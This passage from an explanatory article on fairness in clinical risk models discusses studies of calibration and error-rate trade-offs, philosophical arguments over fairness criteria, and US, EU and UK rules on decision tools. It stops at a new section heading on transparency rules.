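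Foryciarz, Pfohl and colleagues, in *Evaluating algorithmic fairness in the presence of clinical guidelines*, tested how trying to equalise error rates affects these thresholds. Their data came from six American cohort studies and covered 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 who had no history of cardiovascular disease and were not taking statins at the start. Ten-year incidence ranged from 5.7% in Black women to 10.4% in non-Black men.

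The first model was an ordinary logistic regression. The second was the same model with its scores recalibrated separately for Black women, Black men, non-Black women and non-Black men. The third was retrained with a penalty on differences in error rates between the groups at the two thresholds. The table shows the actual risk of people whose score is exactly at each threshold. The spread is the standard deviation of that risk across the four groups.

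| Model | Actual risk at a score of 7.5% | Actual risk at a score of 20% | Spread between groups, at 7.5% / 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.3% | 19.4% | 0.4 / 1.6 points |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% | under 0.4 / 3.8 points |
| Penalised for unequal error rates | 4.2% | 43.6% | 1.1 / 3.9 points |

The penalised model had almost the same AUC as the ordinary one (0.822 against 0.827), so a hospital that checked only AUC would have missed the difference between them. Yet a doctor who used the penalised model with the guidelines would consider statins for people with a risk of 4.2%, below even the range that the guidelines call borderline. The doctor would also not classify a patient with a 30% risk as high-risk, because that patient would score less than 20%. The thresholds shifted by different amounts in different groups, so patients with equal risks could get different advice.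 The penalty reduced the spread in false positive rates at the 7.5% threshold only from 9.4 percentage points to 5.4.

Recalibrating by group had the opposite effect. At 7.5%, it brought the scores closer to the actual risks in every group, but the spread in false negative rates grew from 2.0 points to 3.8. At 20%, it moved the scores further from the actual risks for some groups. Black men with that score had an actual risk of about 17% before recalibration and 27% after. Foryciarz and colleagues suspect that the recalibration sample was too small. It was a tenth of their data and would have included only about two dozen Black men who had a heart attack or stroke.

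Foryciarz and colleagues measured the miscalibration caused by one training method, and a different method might cause less. By Lazar and Vijaykumar's test, described earlier, the same incidence figures allow a calibrated score with equal error rates at a threshold of 7.5% if the AUC is at least about 0.61 in every group, assuming normally distributed underlying scores. A model with an overall AUC of 0.83 probably meets that condition. But such a score would be coarser and would usually involve some random decisions, and Foryciarz and colleagues wanted equal error rates at two thresholds.

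### Would any group of patients be better off?

Lower accuracy might be acceptable if it led to better treatment for a group that the ordinary model served badly. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for such a gain in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*. They again predicted cardiovascular disease over ten years, this time from American insurance claims for people aged 40 to 75. They judged each model by its net benefit, which weighs the benefits of treatment against its harms, and assumed that statins cut everyone's risk by 27.5%.

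No fairness method consistently gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training on everyone's data, whether the groups were defined by sex, ethnicity or conditions such as type 2 diabetes. Methods designed to improve results in the group for which the model worked worst did not raise the AUC in any group and usually lowered it substantially. Training a separate model for each group sometimes worked about as well as ordinary training, mainly for the largest groups.

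A few methods brought small gains in net benefit at one threshold or the other, entirely because of better calibration. Once the researchers adjusted each model's thresholds to correct for miscalibration, the ordinary model was at least as good for every group.

A light penalty for unequal error rates did little harm and even improved calibration, because the ordinary model had overestimated risk in every group. A heavy penalty pushed everyone's score towards the average incidence. Error rates then became nearly equal because the scores hardly varied, but low-risk patients scored too high and high-risk patients too low. Most of the loss in net benefit came from this distortion rather than from the fall in AUC. A clinic could recover much of the loss by choosing new thresholds to match the actual risks, but the error rates would then probably diverge again.

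The result assumes that records capture heart attacks and strokes equally well in every group, and that there is no limit on how many people can have the treatment. The second assumption is reasonable for statins, which are cheap, but not for home blood pressure monitors that a clinic has to ration.

### What recent audits add

British doctors use QRISK3, QDiabetes and QStroke to estimate the ten-year risks of cardiovascular disease, type 2 diabetes and stroke. In 2025, researchers compared the predictions with outcomes for between 406,000 and 490,000 people in UK Biobank, a study of volunteers. All three models overestimated risk, perhaps partly because the volunteers are healthier than average. False negative rates and specificity differed by more than the researchers' tolerance between ethnic groups and between people with different incomes, levels of education and levels of local deprivation.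 Both measures were similar for immigrants and people born in Britain.

The ethnic differences in QDiabetes were the opposite of those in QRISK3. This could happen if the ethnic groups with more diabetes had less cardiovascular disease, since each model would then detect a larger share of cases in the groups where the disease it predicts is more common. Checking this would require each group's incidence and error rates.

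A model that predicts hypertension is closer to the invented clinic example. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Predicting Early Onset Hypertension in the US*, Wu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a national survey of 9,850 adults aged 18 to 55, of whom 1,647 had been diagnosed with hypertension. On a test set of 2,955 people, the model correctly flagged 419 of the 494 with hypertension (a sensitivity of 85%) and wrongly flagged 1,060 of the 2,461 without it (a false positive rate of 43%).

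Wu and colleagues report that sensitivity was 11 points higher in Hispanic people than in White people, 8 points higher in Asian people and slightly lower in African Americans. They also report that the model flagged older and heavier people less often. That is hard to believe, because greater age and a higher body mass index raised the model's predicted risk of hypertension the most. The higher sensitivity in Hispanic people is also surprising, because being Hispanic lowered a person's score. The simplest explanation is that the article reversed the signs of the differences.

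If so, the results would fit the base rates. African Americans made up 16.9% of people with hypertension and 12.5% of those without, which implies that about 19.5% of African Americans had hypertension, compared with 14.5% of everyone else. A calibrated model that works equally well in both groups should find a larger share of the African American cases. However, the article does not report calibration by group, and sensitivity in a group with only 50 of the 494 cases would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

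Using simulated patients, Roy and colleagues compared two ways of adjusting a model after training. Choosing a separate threshold for each group reduced the larger of the two differences in error rates between groups in all 48 runs, by 28.5 points on average. Recalibrating each group gave more accurate probabilities but reduced that difference in only 19 runs. These results agree with the theory, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a real clinic, because the researchers created the disparities in the data.

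Even limited audits like these are unusual. For *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) selected 45 recent high-impact articles on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19 from a search in November 2023. None reported a fairness metric. Six of the 23 articles on cardiovascular disease and two of the 22 on COVID-19 used separate models for men and women, but none used separate models for ethnic groups. Reporting may have improved since then, but neither of the diabetes and hypertension models discussed earlier, from 2025 and 2026, came with results by group.

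### Why even the best possible model shows gaps

Unequal error rates in an audit do not by themselves show that the developer did a poor job. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, using an ideal model that gives each patient the exact probability implied by the recorded features. Even this model's error rates will usually differ between groups, and more data will not change that.

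Suppose that in both groups at the invented clinic, 80% of older patients and 40% of younger ones have hypertension. Three-quarters of group A and one-quarter of group B are older, so the base rates are again 70% and 50%. If the clinic records only age, the best possible model gives older patients a score of 0.8 and younger ones 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags all the older patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
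|---|---|---|
| Older patients, of whom hypertensive | 750, 600 | 250, 200 |
| Younger patients, of whom hypertensive | 250, 100 | 750, 300 |
| Sensitivity | 600/700 = 86% | 200/500 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 150/300 = 50% | 50/500 = 10% |

The scores are exactly right for every patient the clinic can distinguish, but the model finds more than twice as large a share of the cases in group A. An auditor can check whether age explains this by giving group A the same age mix as group B. Each older patient in group A then counts as a third of a person, and each younger one as three. Sensitivity in group A falls to 40% and the false positive rate to 10%, the same as in group B. (Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to match each group, which leads to the same conclusion here.)

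Adjusting for age works in this example because patients of the same age have the same risk in both groups. If the groups differ in another way, an auditor has to compare different sets of patients.

| How the groups differ | Patients to compare | When an ideal model should show no gap |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of features, but the same risk for people with the same features | Those with the same features | Whether or not the model uses group membership |
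| Different base rates, but people with the disease have the same mix of features in both groups, and so do people without it | Those with the same true condition | Only if the model does not use group membership |
| The same features imply different risks for some other reason | Those with the same score | Only if the model uses group membership |

The clinic's original flags, which had equal error rates, are an example of the middle row. A model that doesn't use a patient's group can have equal error rates there, but its scores cannot be accurate in both groups. Adding group membership makes the scores accurate but the error rates unequal.

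Leaving group membership out of a risk model can make decisions considerably worse for patients. *Designing equitable algorithms* uses diabetes screening as an example, comparing models with and without race and ethnicity. Without them, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would have a screening that was likely to do them more harm than good.

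These adjustments can also make a bad model look acceptable. If the clinic's model flagged the younger patients instead of the older ones, its error rates would still match after adjustment for age. An auditor should therefore report the unadjusted figures too, and check that the model predicts well in each group. Adjustment can't correct for unrepresentative data. If patients are missing for reasons related to both their group and their outcome, a model can pass the test on the data and still be wrong about the population.

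Treatment can also make an accurate model look miscalibrated. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 20% risk, and doctors give half of them a drug that halves it. Only 150 will fall ill instead of 200, so an accurate model of untreated risk will appear to overestimate risk by 5 percentage points. If doctors treat one group more than another, the model will look worse calibrated in the group treated more. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) corrects for this by estimating what would have happened without treatment. The 2022 statin study partly addressed the problem by ending each person's follow-up at the first statin prescription.

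Neher and Wolfson's method also searches for groups that researchers did not choose in advance. It repeatedly splits patients by the characteristic for which predictions and outcomes differ most. In six models of death after a heart attack, the recurring characteristics were age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure. An audit by sex and ethnicity alone would have missed most of these.

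### Are the gaps as large as base rates predict?

Across the Stanford experiments, pushing models strongly towards equal error rates damaged calibration, and no group reliably gained from it. The experiments share authors and a general method, so their results are not fully independent evidence.

Base rates also appear to influence the gaps in error rates. In the 2022 statin study, the ordinary model's sensitivity and false positive rate at each threshold followed the order of the groups' incidence, with both highest for Black patients and lowest for Asian patients. This supports the theory's prediction about which groups have higher rates, but not yet its prediction about how much higher.

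We can roughly check the size of the trade-off using data from Foryciarz and colleagues. The next table shows how a calibrated model would perform at the 7.5% threshold if it had an AUC of 0.827 in every group and normally distributed underlying scores, so that the groups differed only in incidence.

| | Ten-year incidence | Predicted sensitivity | Predicted false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
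| Black women | 5.7% | 67% | 19% |
| Non-Black women | 6.0% | 68% | 20% |
| Black men | 8.2% | 77% | 27% |
| Non-Black men | 10.4% | 82% | 34% |

A difference in incidence of less than 5 points therefore leads to a difference of about 15 points in each error rate. The predicted spread in false positive rates is 6.4 points, compared with 9.4 in the actual model. The predicted spread in false negative rates is 6.3 points, compared with 2.0 in the actual model.

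Base rates alone would account for about two-thirds of the spread in false positive rates, and would predict more variation in missed cases than was observed. Both discrepancies could arise if the model worked less well in men than in women. For example, with an AUC of 0.77 in men and 0.85 in women, the predicted spread would be 10.6 points for false positive rates and 4.0 points for missed cases. Foryciarz and colleagues found that AUC differed between groups.

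Differences in AUC probably mattered even more in the readmission model, where the highest and lowest readmission rates were only 1.4 points apart. An auditor who finds unequal error rates should therefore compare how well the model ranks patients in each group before attributing the gap to base rates. Better data might reduce a gap that comes from poor ranking.

The figures for missed cases are too uncertain to show how much each cause contributes. The statin test set included only about two dozen Black men who had a heart attack or stroke, so the model's sensitivity for them is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way.

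## Which criterion should a clinical model meet?

Because of the impossibility theorems, a clinic has to choose between calibration and equal error rates, but the proofs give no reason to prefer either. Philosophers, lawyers and statisticians disagree about which matters. Some would keep calibration, some equal error rates, and others would compare what happens to patients and treat both criteria as secondary.

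Suppose a large diabetes clinic uses a calibrated model to help decide which patients to offer ambulatory blood pressure monitoring. The clinic has 1,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B whose blood pressure is normal when a nurse measures it. Outside the clinic, 30% of those in group A and 20% of those in group B have high blood pressure, which the monitoring would detect.

| Score | Group A: patients | of whom hypertensive | Group B: patients | of whom hypertensive |
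|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 80 | 200 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 600 | 60 |

### From harms to a threshold

Monitoring helps a patient who has hidden hypertension and is a nuisance to one who doesn't. Let $B$ be the benefit of monitoring someone with the condition, compared with missing it, and let $H$ be the harm of monitoring someone without it, compared with leaving that person alone. If a patient's probability of hypertension is $p$, the expected gain from monitoring is

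$$pB - (1-p)H$$

This is positive when $p$ is above

$$t = \frac{H}{H+B}$$

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives the same threshold from separate costs and benefits for each of the four possible outcomes, and Long derives it from the outcomes' values. If the clinic thinks finding one case is worth monitoring five patients needlessly, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. Data can inform that judgement, but somebody still has to decide how bad each mistake is.

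Adding up the gains over all $N$ patients gives $B$ for each true positive minus $H$ for each false positive. Dividing by $B$ and by $N$ gives the net benefit:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{1}{N}\left(TP - \frac{t}{1-t}\,FP\right)$$

With a threshold of 1/6, each false positive cancels a fifth of a true positive. If the clinic monitors everyone who scores 0.5 or 0.2, it finds 280 cases in group A and monitors 520 people needlessly, so the net benefit is (280 − 104)/1,000 = 0.176. In group B it finds 140 cases and monitors 260 people needlessly, so the net benefit is (140 − 52)/1,000 = 0.088.

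A patient with a calibrated score of $s$ adds, on average,

$$s - (1-s)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{s-t}{1-t}$$

to the total. That is positive above the threshold and negative below it, whichever group the patient belongs to. No other rule based on these scores can therefore do better, in either group or overall, as long as $B$ and $H$ are the same for everyone and there are enough monitors.

### The case for calibration

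Without calibration, patients with the same risk can get different treatment under a common threshold, as with the penalised statin model. Long argues that understating one group's risk amounts to setting a higher threshold for that group, which treats its missed cases as less serious even though nobody decided they were.

The other half of the argument is that unequal error rates are a poor sign of unfair treatment. At the 17% threshold, the clinic's results look like this:

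| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 800 | 400 |
| Sensitivity | 93% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 74% | 33% |
| PPV | 35% | 35% |

The clinic treats patients with the same risk identically, yet it misses 7% of the cases in group A and 30% of those in group B. A larger share of group B's cases are among patients with a risk of only 10%, and the model cannot distinguish these cases from the healthy majority at that risk.

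Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A clinic applies one standard to everybody if the patients who only just qualify for a monitor have the same risk in each group, and here that risk is 20% in both. But error rates average over all the other patients as well. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that differences in error rates reflect the spread of risk within each group more than the quality of the decisions.

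Correcting such a difference can harm patients. In the diabetes screening example from *Designing equitable algorithms*, people benefit from a blood test if their risk is above 1.5%. Screening at that threshold misses 1.7% of White people with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian people with it. Thresholds of 0.9% for White people and 2.5% for Asian people would bring both figures to 0.7%. But White people with a 1% risk would then take a test that is likely to do them more harm than good, and Asian people with a 2% risk would not get a test that would probably help them.

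The strongest objection is that a calibrated score can still be used to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores loan applicants only by neighbourhood. If Black and White applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but creditworthy Black applicants in poorer areas get no loans. A clinic could do something similar through neglect. If it recorded nothing useful about group B, everyone in that group would get a calibrated score of 0.2, and the first 400 monitors would all go to group A. Calibration is therefore worth little unless the clinic also uses the information it has, or could easily collect, to distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients within each group.

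### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden made the best-known argument that fairness does not require the other criteria, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). In his example, each person receives a random coin and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. Every coin has a label showing its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses that number as the person's score, ignoring the rooms, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

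Room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at the labelled rates, room A gets 9 + 1 = 10 heads and room B gets 6 + 4 = 10. Both rooms have a base rate of 50%, so the impossibility theorems do not apply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, coins that land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, coins that land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
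| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| PPV | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 7/8 = 88% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Predicted heads | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |

The scores are calibrated in both rooms, but they violate the other ten criteria that Hedden considers, including class balance, equalised odds and predictive parity. Nobody could make better predictions, and it is hard to see who has been treated unfairly. Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness, though violating one may still be evidence that something is wrong. The argument for calibration is weaker. Hedden relies on its being the only criterion that the example does not rule out, and on the familiar point that a score should have the same value as evidence in every group.

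*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) replies that a coin's label describes that coin alone and could be established by tossing it many times. A patient's next ten years happen only once, so the patient's score has to come from what happened to other people. The paper argues that this is open to a moral objection that doesn't apply to coins, because people have some claim to be treated as individuals. Hedden's example would then show only that equal error rates are unnecessary for predictions like those about coins, and clinical models might still need them.

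Hedden's article gives a partial answer. If the subjects of any calibrated model of human behaviour, even one built on other people's data, are randomly assigned to two rooms, the model's error rates may differ between the rooms, but nobody is wronged because of the room they are in. The remaining difference, which Hedden accepts, is that ethnic groups have a history and rooms don't. Viganò and colleagues are right that the coin example leaves the question open for real groups. But a claim to be treated as an individual is a strange basis for equalised odds, which usually requires a clinic to treat two patients with the same risk differently because of their group.

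Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticises calibration, the remaining criterion. Every patient belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated in some of them and miscalibrated in others. For instance, 40 of the 200 group B patients who score 0.2 are hypertensive. If half of the 200 are men, 28 of the 40 cases could be men and 12 women. The risk at a score of 0.2 would then be 28% for men and 12% for women, on opposite sides of the threshold, even though the model is calibrated in groups A and B. Only a perfect model is calibrated in every group one can define, because for any other model one can define a group that contains only its mistakes.

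Hu's point refutes the claim that calibration by ethnicity guarantees every patient a score with the same meaning. It is not a reason to prefer equal error rates, since Hu shows that those also depend on the choice of groups. A clinic should check calibration by sex, age and other important characteristics, and by combinations of them where it has enough patients.

### The case for equal error rates

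A patient with hidden hypertension whom the clinic fails to monitor may not care that the score was accurate on average. That patient cares about the chance of being found, which is 70% in group B instead of 93%. Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity criterion addresses this complaint. It is most persuasive where a flag brings help, as it usually does in medicine, because patients who are missed then lose help they need.

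Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies an unequal outcome should have equal prospects, regardless of their social group. This principle explains why both sides can sound right, since it supports equal sensitivity if having hypertension justifies a monitor, but equal treatment of equal scores if a high risk on the available evidence justifies it. The second reading seems more natural for ambulatory monitoring, because the purpose of the monitor is to find out who has hypertension. The first reading is clearly right for treatment after a diagnosis, when the clinic knows who is ill.

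The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that calibration mainly concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness also concerns what to do. She proposed comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate between groups, because a difference might show that a decision-maker weighs the two mistakes differently for each group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a similar view from Babic and Johnson King, who see the balance of false positives and false negatives as a sign of whether someone cares equally about each group.

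Infra-marginality is a serious problem for this test. The clinic weighs one missed case against five needless monitorings in both groups, yet the ratio is about 11 in group A and 1.1 in group B. Someone who saw only the ratios could wrongly conclude that the clinic was ten times as worried about missing a case in group A. An unequal ratio can be at most possible evidence of unfairness, which is how Hellman treats it.

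Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that fairness requires calibration in some contexts but not in others. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which involves treating members of a social group worse. In their examples, a recommendation system's uncalibrated scores leave one group worse off, which counts as discrimination, while a judge's uncalibrated scores leave neither group worse off and so do not. This view is plausible, and it makes the question for a clinic whether wrong scores leave patients worse off. They usually do when the decision threshold is based on harms, unless the clinic knows about the errors and adjusts for them.

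The main objection to equal error rates is that a clinic would have to make worse decisions about some patients to achieve them. If the clinic has plenty of monitors, the least harmful way to equalise sensitivity is to stop offering them to 350 of the group A patients with a 20% risk. Sensitivity in group A falls to 70%, 70 more people with hypertension go undetected, and nobody in group B benefits. The clinic could instead raise sensitivity in group B by monitoring 467 patients with a 10% risk. It would find 47 more cases but monitor 420 people needlessly, which does more harm than good by the clinic's own weights.

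Long argues that the complaint behind the demand for equal error rates is confused in any case. For example, a teacher's B grades might be correct 80% of the time. In one class, 20 students deserve an A and 2 of them get a B. In another, 10 deserve an A and 4 of them get a B. The false positive rate, meaning the share of students deserving an A who get a B, is 10% in the first class and 40% in the second. But Long sees no reason for a student wrongly given a B in the second class to wish to be in the first, where the same teacher would mark the paper by the same standard.

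If the clinic misses many cases in group B because it lacks the right measurements for them, those patients can reasonably object to the model, even though a different threshold is the wrong remedy. The encyclopedia attributes a standard of this kind to Lazar and Stone, who hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others.

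Equalised odds may not push developers towards such improvements, despite the hopes of Hardt and colleagues, because error rates are a poor measure of how well a model predicts. Corbett-Davies and Goel built a model of violent reoffending from the COMPAS data. Its AUC was similar for Black defendants (0.76) and White defendants (0.75), but its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. When the researchers equalised the rates by discarding information about Black defendants, the AUC for that group fell to 0.57, which is barely better than guessing.

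### When there are too few monitors

Suppose the clinic can monitor only 600 of the 2,000 patients. The threshold based on harms would select 1,200, so the clinic must turn away people who would benefit. The table compares four ways of allocating the monitors. Within each group, every rule selects the riskiest patients first.

| Rule | Monitors, A / B | Cases found, A / B | Sensitivity, A / B | Total found |
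|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score first | 400 / 200 | 200 / 100 | 67% / 50% | 300 |
| Equal sensitivity | 338 / 262 | 169 / 112 | 56% / 56% | 281 |
| Equal numbers of monitors | 300 / 300 | 150 / 120 | 50% / 60% | 270 |
| Worse-off group first | 600 / 0 | 240 / 0 | 80% / 0% | 240 |

Supporters of calibration and of net benefit would both choose the first rule, which is in effect a single threshold just below 0.5. The case for equal sensitivity is stronger than it was when monitors were plentiful. It now misses 19 more of the 300 cases than the first rule does, and group B gains something from the change. A clinic that thought group B had been neglected in the past could defend accepting those missed cases.

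The last rule follows from a different idea of equity. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, point out that ordinary net benefit is zero in every group if nobody gets treatment, although such a policy would hurt the group with more disease most. They therefore add each group's starting position:

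$$\text{subgroup net benefit} = 1 - p + \lambda \times \text{net benefit}$$

Here $p$ is the base rate and $\lambda$ is the share of the disease's harm that treatment removes. A group in which nobody is ill scores 1. When resources are limited, helping the worse-off group can conflict with helping everyone. Otherwise there is no conflict, because a clinic can choose the best policy for each group separately.

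If treatment removes half the harm, group A scores 0.78 under the first rule and group B scores 0.84. Group A is worse off because more of its members are ill. Giving group A all 600 monitors raises its score only to 0.784 and lowers group B's to 0.80. Few people would accept that exchange. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend plotting the whole range of compromises instead of going straight to the extreme. When they capped lung cancer screening at 3% or 1% of the population, the overall benefit varied very little along that range, so a clinic could favour deprived patients and lose almost none of it.

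Two egalitarian rules can therefore require opposite changes. Equalising sensitivity moves monitors from group A to group B, whereas helping the worse-off group moves them from B to A. A clinic aiming for equity has to specify whether it means equal chances of detection or less illness in the group that has the most.

### Separate thresholds when the harms differ

A single threshold is best only if mistakes do the same harm in both groups. Suppose untreated hypertension led to twice as many strokes in group A as in group B. Finding a case in group A would then justify ten needless monitorings instead of five. The threshold for group A would fall to 1/11, or 9%, and everyone in the group would qualify for monitoring. Sensitivity would be 100% in group A and 70% in group B, so using different thresholds, though justified, would make the error rates even less equal.

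Long accepts separate thresholds for reasons like this one, and suggests that pre-trial detention may do more damage to Black defendants and their communities. This justification rests on the harms, not on the base rates, whereas equalising error rates requires different thresholds whatever the harms are. Long allows that a high false positive rate can indirectly become a reason for a higher threshold, because each further needless detention may do more damage in a community where many people have already suffered one.

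But group membership is often a crude guide to harm. If the extra strokes in group A were due to kidney disease, the clinic should lower the threshold for patients with kidney disease in both groups. The clinic should also take care with differences in burden. If a day with a monitor costs many group B patients a day's pay, the formula would give group B a higher threshold and fewer monitors, because monitoring is a greater burden for those patients. Paying them for the lost day would be fairer than leaving their hypertension undetected.

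### Should the model use race or sex?

Using race or sex as a predictor changes the risk score itself, whereas separate thresholds change only what a clinic does with it. As the previous section showed, leaving race out of a diabetes model can cause some patients to miss a useful screening test and others to get a needless one, because the scores are miscalibrated. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, a model based only on age and weight gives a 30-year-old Asian patient a risk of 1.15%, but the actual rate among Asian patients with that score is close to 2%. In the 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues calculate that applying a 1.5% threshold to such a model's scores amounts to using a threshold of about 1% for White patients and 3% for Asian patients.

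Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found a similar loss from leaving ethnicity out of a model that selects people in UK Biobank for a diabetes prevention programme. The model raised the subgroup net benefit of Asian patients by 55 per 10,000 with ethnicity as a predictor, but by only 23 per 10,000 without it.

Sex can matter just as much. In the COMPAS data, women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a judge who treats equal scores as equal risk will be too harsh on women.

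The objections to using race are mostly about its effects outside the model. Doctors and patients may take a race term as proof of inherent biological differences, when the differences could come from diet, income or past medical care. Racial categories are also imprecise, and patients may lose trust in a clinic that appears to judge them by race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge these concerns and accept that they sometimes outweigh the loss of accuracy from leaving race out, which can be smaller than expected.

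American medicine has recently moved away from using race as a predictor. The older equation for estimating kidney function gave Black patients a result about 16% higher than it gave other patients of the same age and sex with the same blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The higher result could delay a diagnosis of kidney disease or a place on a transplant list. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a version without race. The new equation tends to slightly underestimate kidney function in Black patients and overestimate it in others. Adding a second blood test, for cystatin C, makes the estimate more accurate without using race. PREVENT, the American Heart Association's 2023 set of equations for cardiovascular risk, also leaves out race but has separate equations for men and women.

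If race improves a model, it is probably a proxy for something the clinic has not measured. The cystatin C test suggests that the best approach is to try to measure that directly. Until the clinic can, it should compare net benefit and calibration in each group with and without the race term. Leaving the term out is easy to defend if little changes, but much harder if the patients it is meant to protect miss out on care as a result.

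### Changing the care instead of the score

Some critics think this debate gives the statistics too much importance. Ben Green and Lily Hu wrote in 2018 that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory" (quoted in the encyclopedia). Hedden, on the opposite side of the debate, reaches a related conclusion. If using a fair predictor has unjust results, the best response may be to leave the predictor alone and change how people act on it, or change the conditions that made the groups different. Hedden compares this to a charge for driving in a city at rush hour, which falls hardest on poor drivers. The city could exempt them, but it might do better to keep the charge and cut their taxes.

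The monitoring example supports this view. With 600 monitors, the choice between highest score first and equal sensitivity changes the number of cases found by 19. With 1,200 monitors, the clinic would find another 120. Ambulatory monitors are also reusable, and each patient needs one for only about a day, so a clinic with too few could keep lending them out over a longer period. The ranking would then affect who has to wait rather than who is never monitored.

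If monitoring became so easy that finding one case outweighed the burden of monitoring nine people needlessly, the threshold would fall below 10%. Everyone would then qualify, and sensitivity would be 100% in both groups. The encyclopedia gives airports, which screen every passenger's bags, as an example of fairness through equal treatment of people with unequal risks.

The choice of criterion still matters, because a clinic with 600 monitors this year has to decide who gets them. But even finding every case would not be enough. If patients in group B cannot afford the drugs or get time off for appointments, equal detection will give them a diagnosis without lowering their blood pressure.

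## Do laws and reporting standards ask for criteria that conflict?

None of the main American, European and British rules on clinical risk models requires a specific fairness criterion, such as calibration or equalised odds, so they do not force a developer to meet two that conflict. Most require developers or hospitals to look for differences between groups of patients and respond reasonably. Someone must still decide which differences amount to discrimination, and that decision raises the conflict between criteria again.

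| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires for groups of patients |
|---|---|---|
| US non-discrimination rule for decision tools | In force | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination |
| US transparency rule for predictive tools in certified health records | In force until December 28 | A fairness measure, which the developer chooses |
| US guidance on AI-enabled medical devices | Not binding | Performance results by subgroup |
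| EU AI Act, duties for medical devices | Not yet applicable | Checks for bias in data, and performance for specific groups where appropriate |
| UK Equality Act 2010 | In force | No unlawful direct or indirect discrimination |

### The American rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers anything from a triage flowchart to an AI model. Under section 92.210 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), hospitals, insurers and other recipients must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of the six characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

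The ban took effect in July 2024 and the two further duties in May 2025. In October 2025 a federal court struck out only the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. Section 92.210 was unaffected, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. Enforcement is less certain. Shortly before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology reported that changing priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online compliance resources had made HHS's intentions less clear.

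The HHS Office for Civil Rights' 2025 letter to health care organisations, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*, explains what counts as a reasonable effort. A hospital could ask vendors which inputs their models use, read published studies, audit a tool in practice or let staff override it. The office expects more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. The letter does not require any particular step or mention sensitivity, calibration or a tolerance.

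The two further duties depend on a model's inputs, which are a poor guide to how it treats different groups. In an American hospital, Alqahtani's hypertension models would trigger these duties because they use age and sex. The Nanjing model might not, since none of its seven predictors directly measures any of the six characteristics. Type of insurance could still affect groups very differently, and the general ban would still apply to the model. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a model faces the same conflict whether or not it uses group membership.

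Two of the office's examples rest on different ideas of discrimination. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, can read too high in patients of colour. The same reading then means a lower true level for those patients, which is a failure of calibration. The concern with the older kidney equation is that its result depends on whether a doctor records the patient as Black. The office suggests replacing it with the version that omits race.

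A hospital can't always satisfy both ideas. If it corrected oximeter readings by ethnicity, the result would depend on a patient's ethnicity, as it did with the old kidney equation. Removing race from the kidney equation left the small errors described earlier, which the office accepts. For oximeters, it recommends training staff to consider other signs of breathing trouble, which avoids the problem by changing the care without adjusting the reading.

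The letter also suggests testing whether a tool's output changes when the recorded race changes. This is a sensible way to find models that need a closer look, but as a standard of fairness, it would rule out every model in which race affects the score, including those where race improves calibration.

### Transparency rules on the way out

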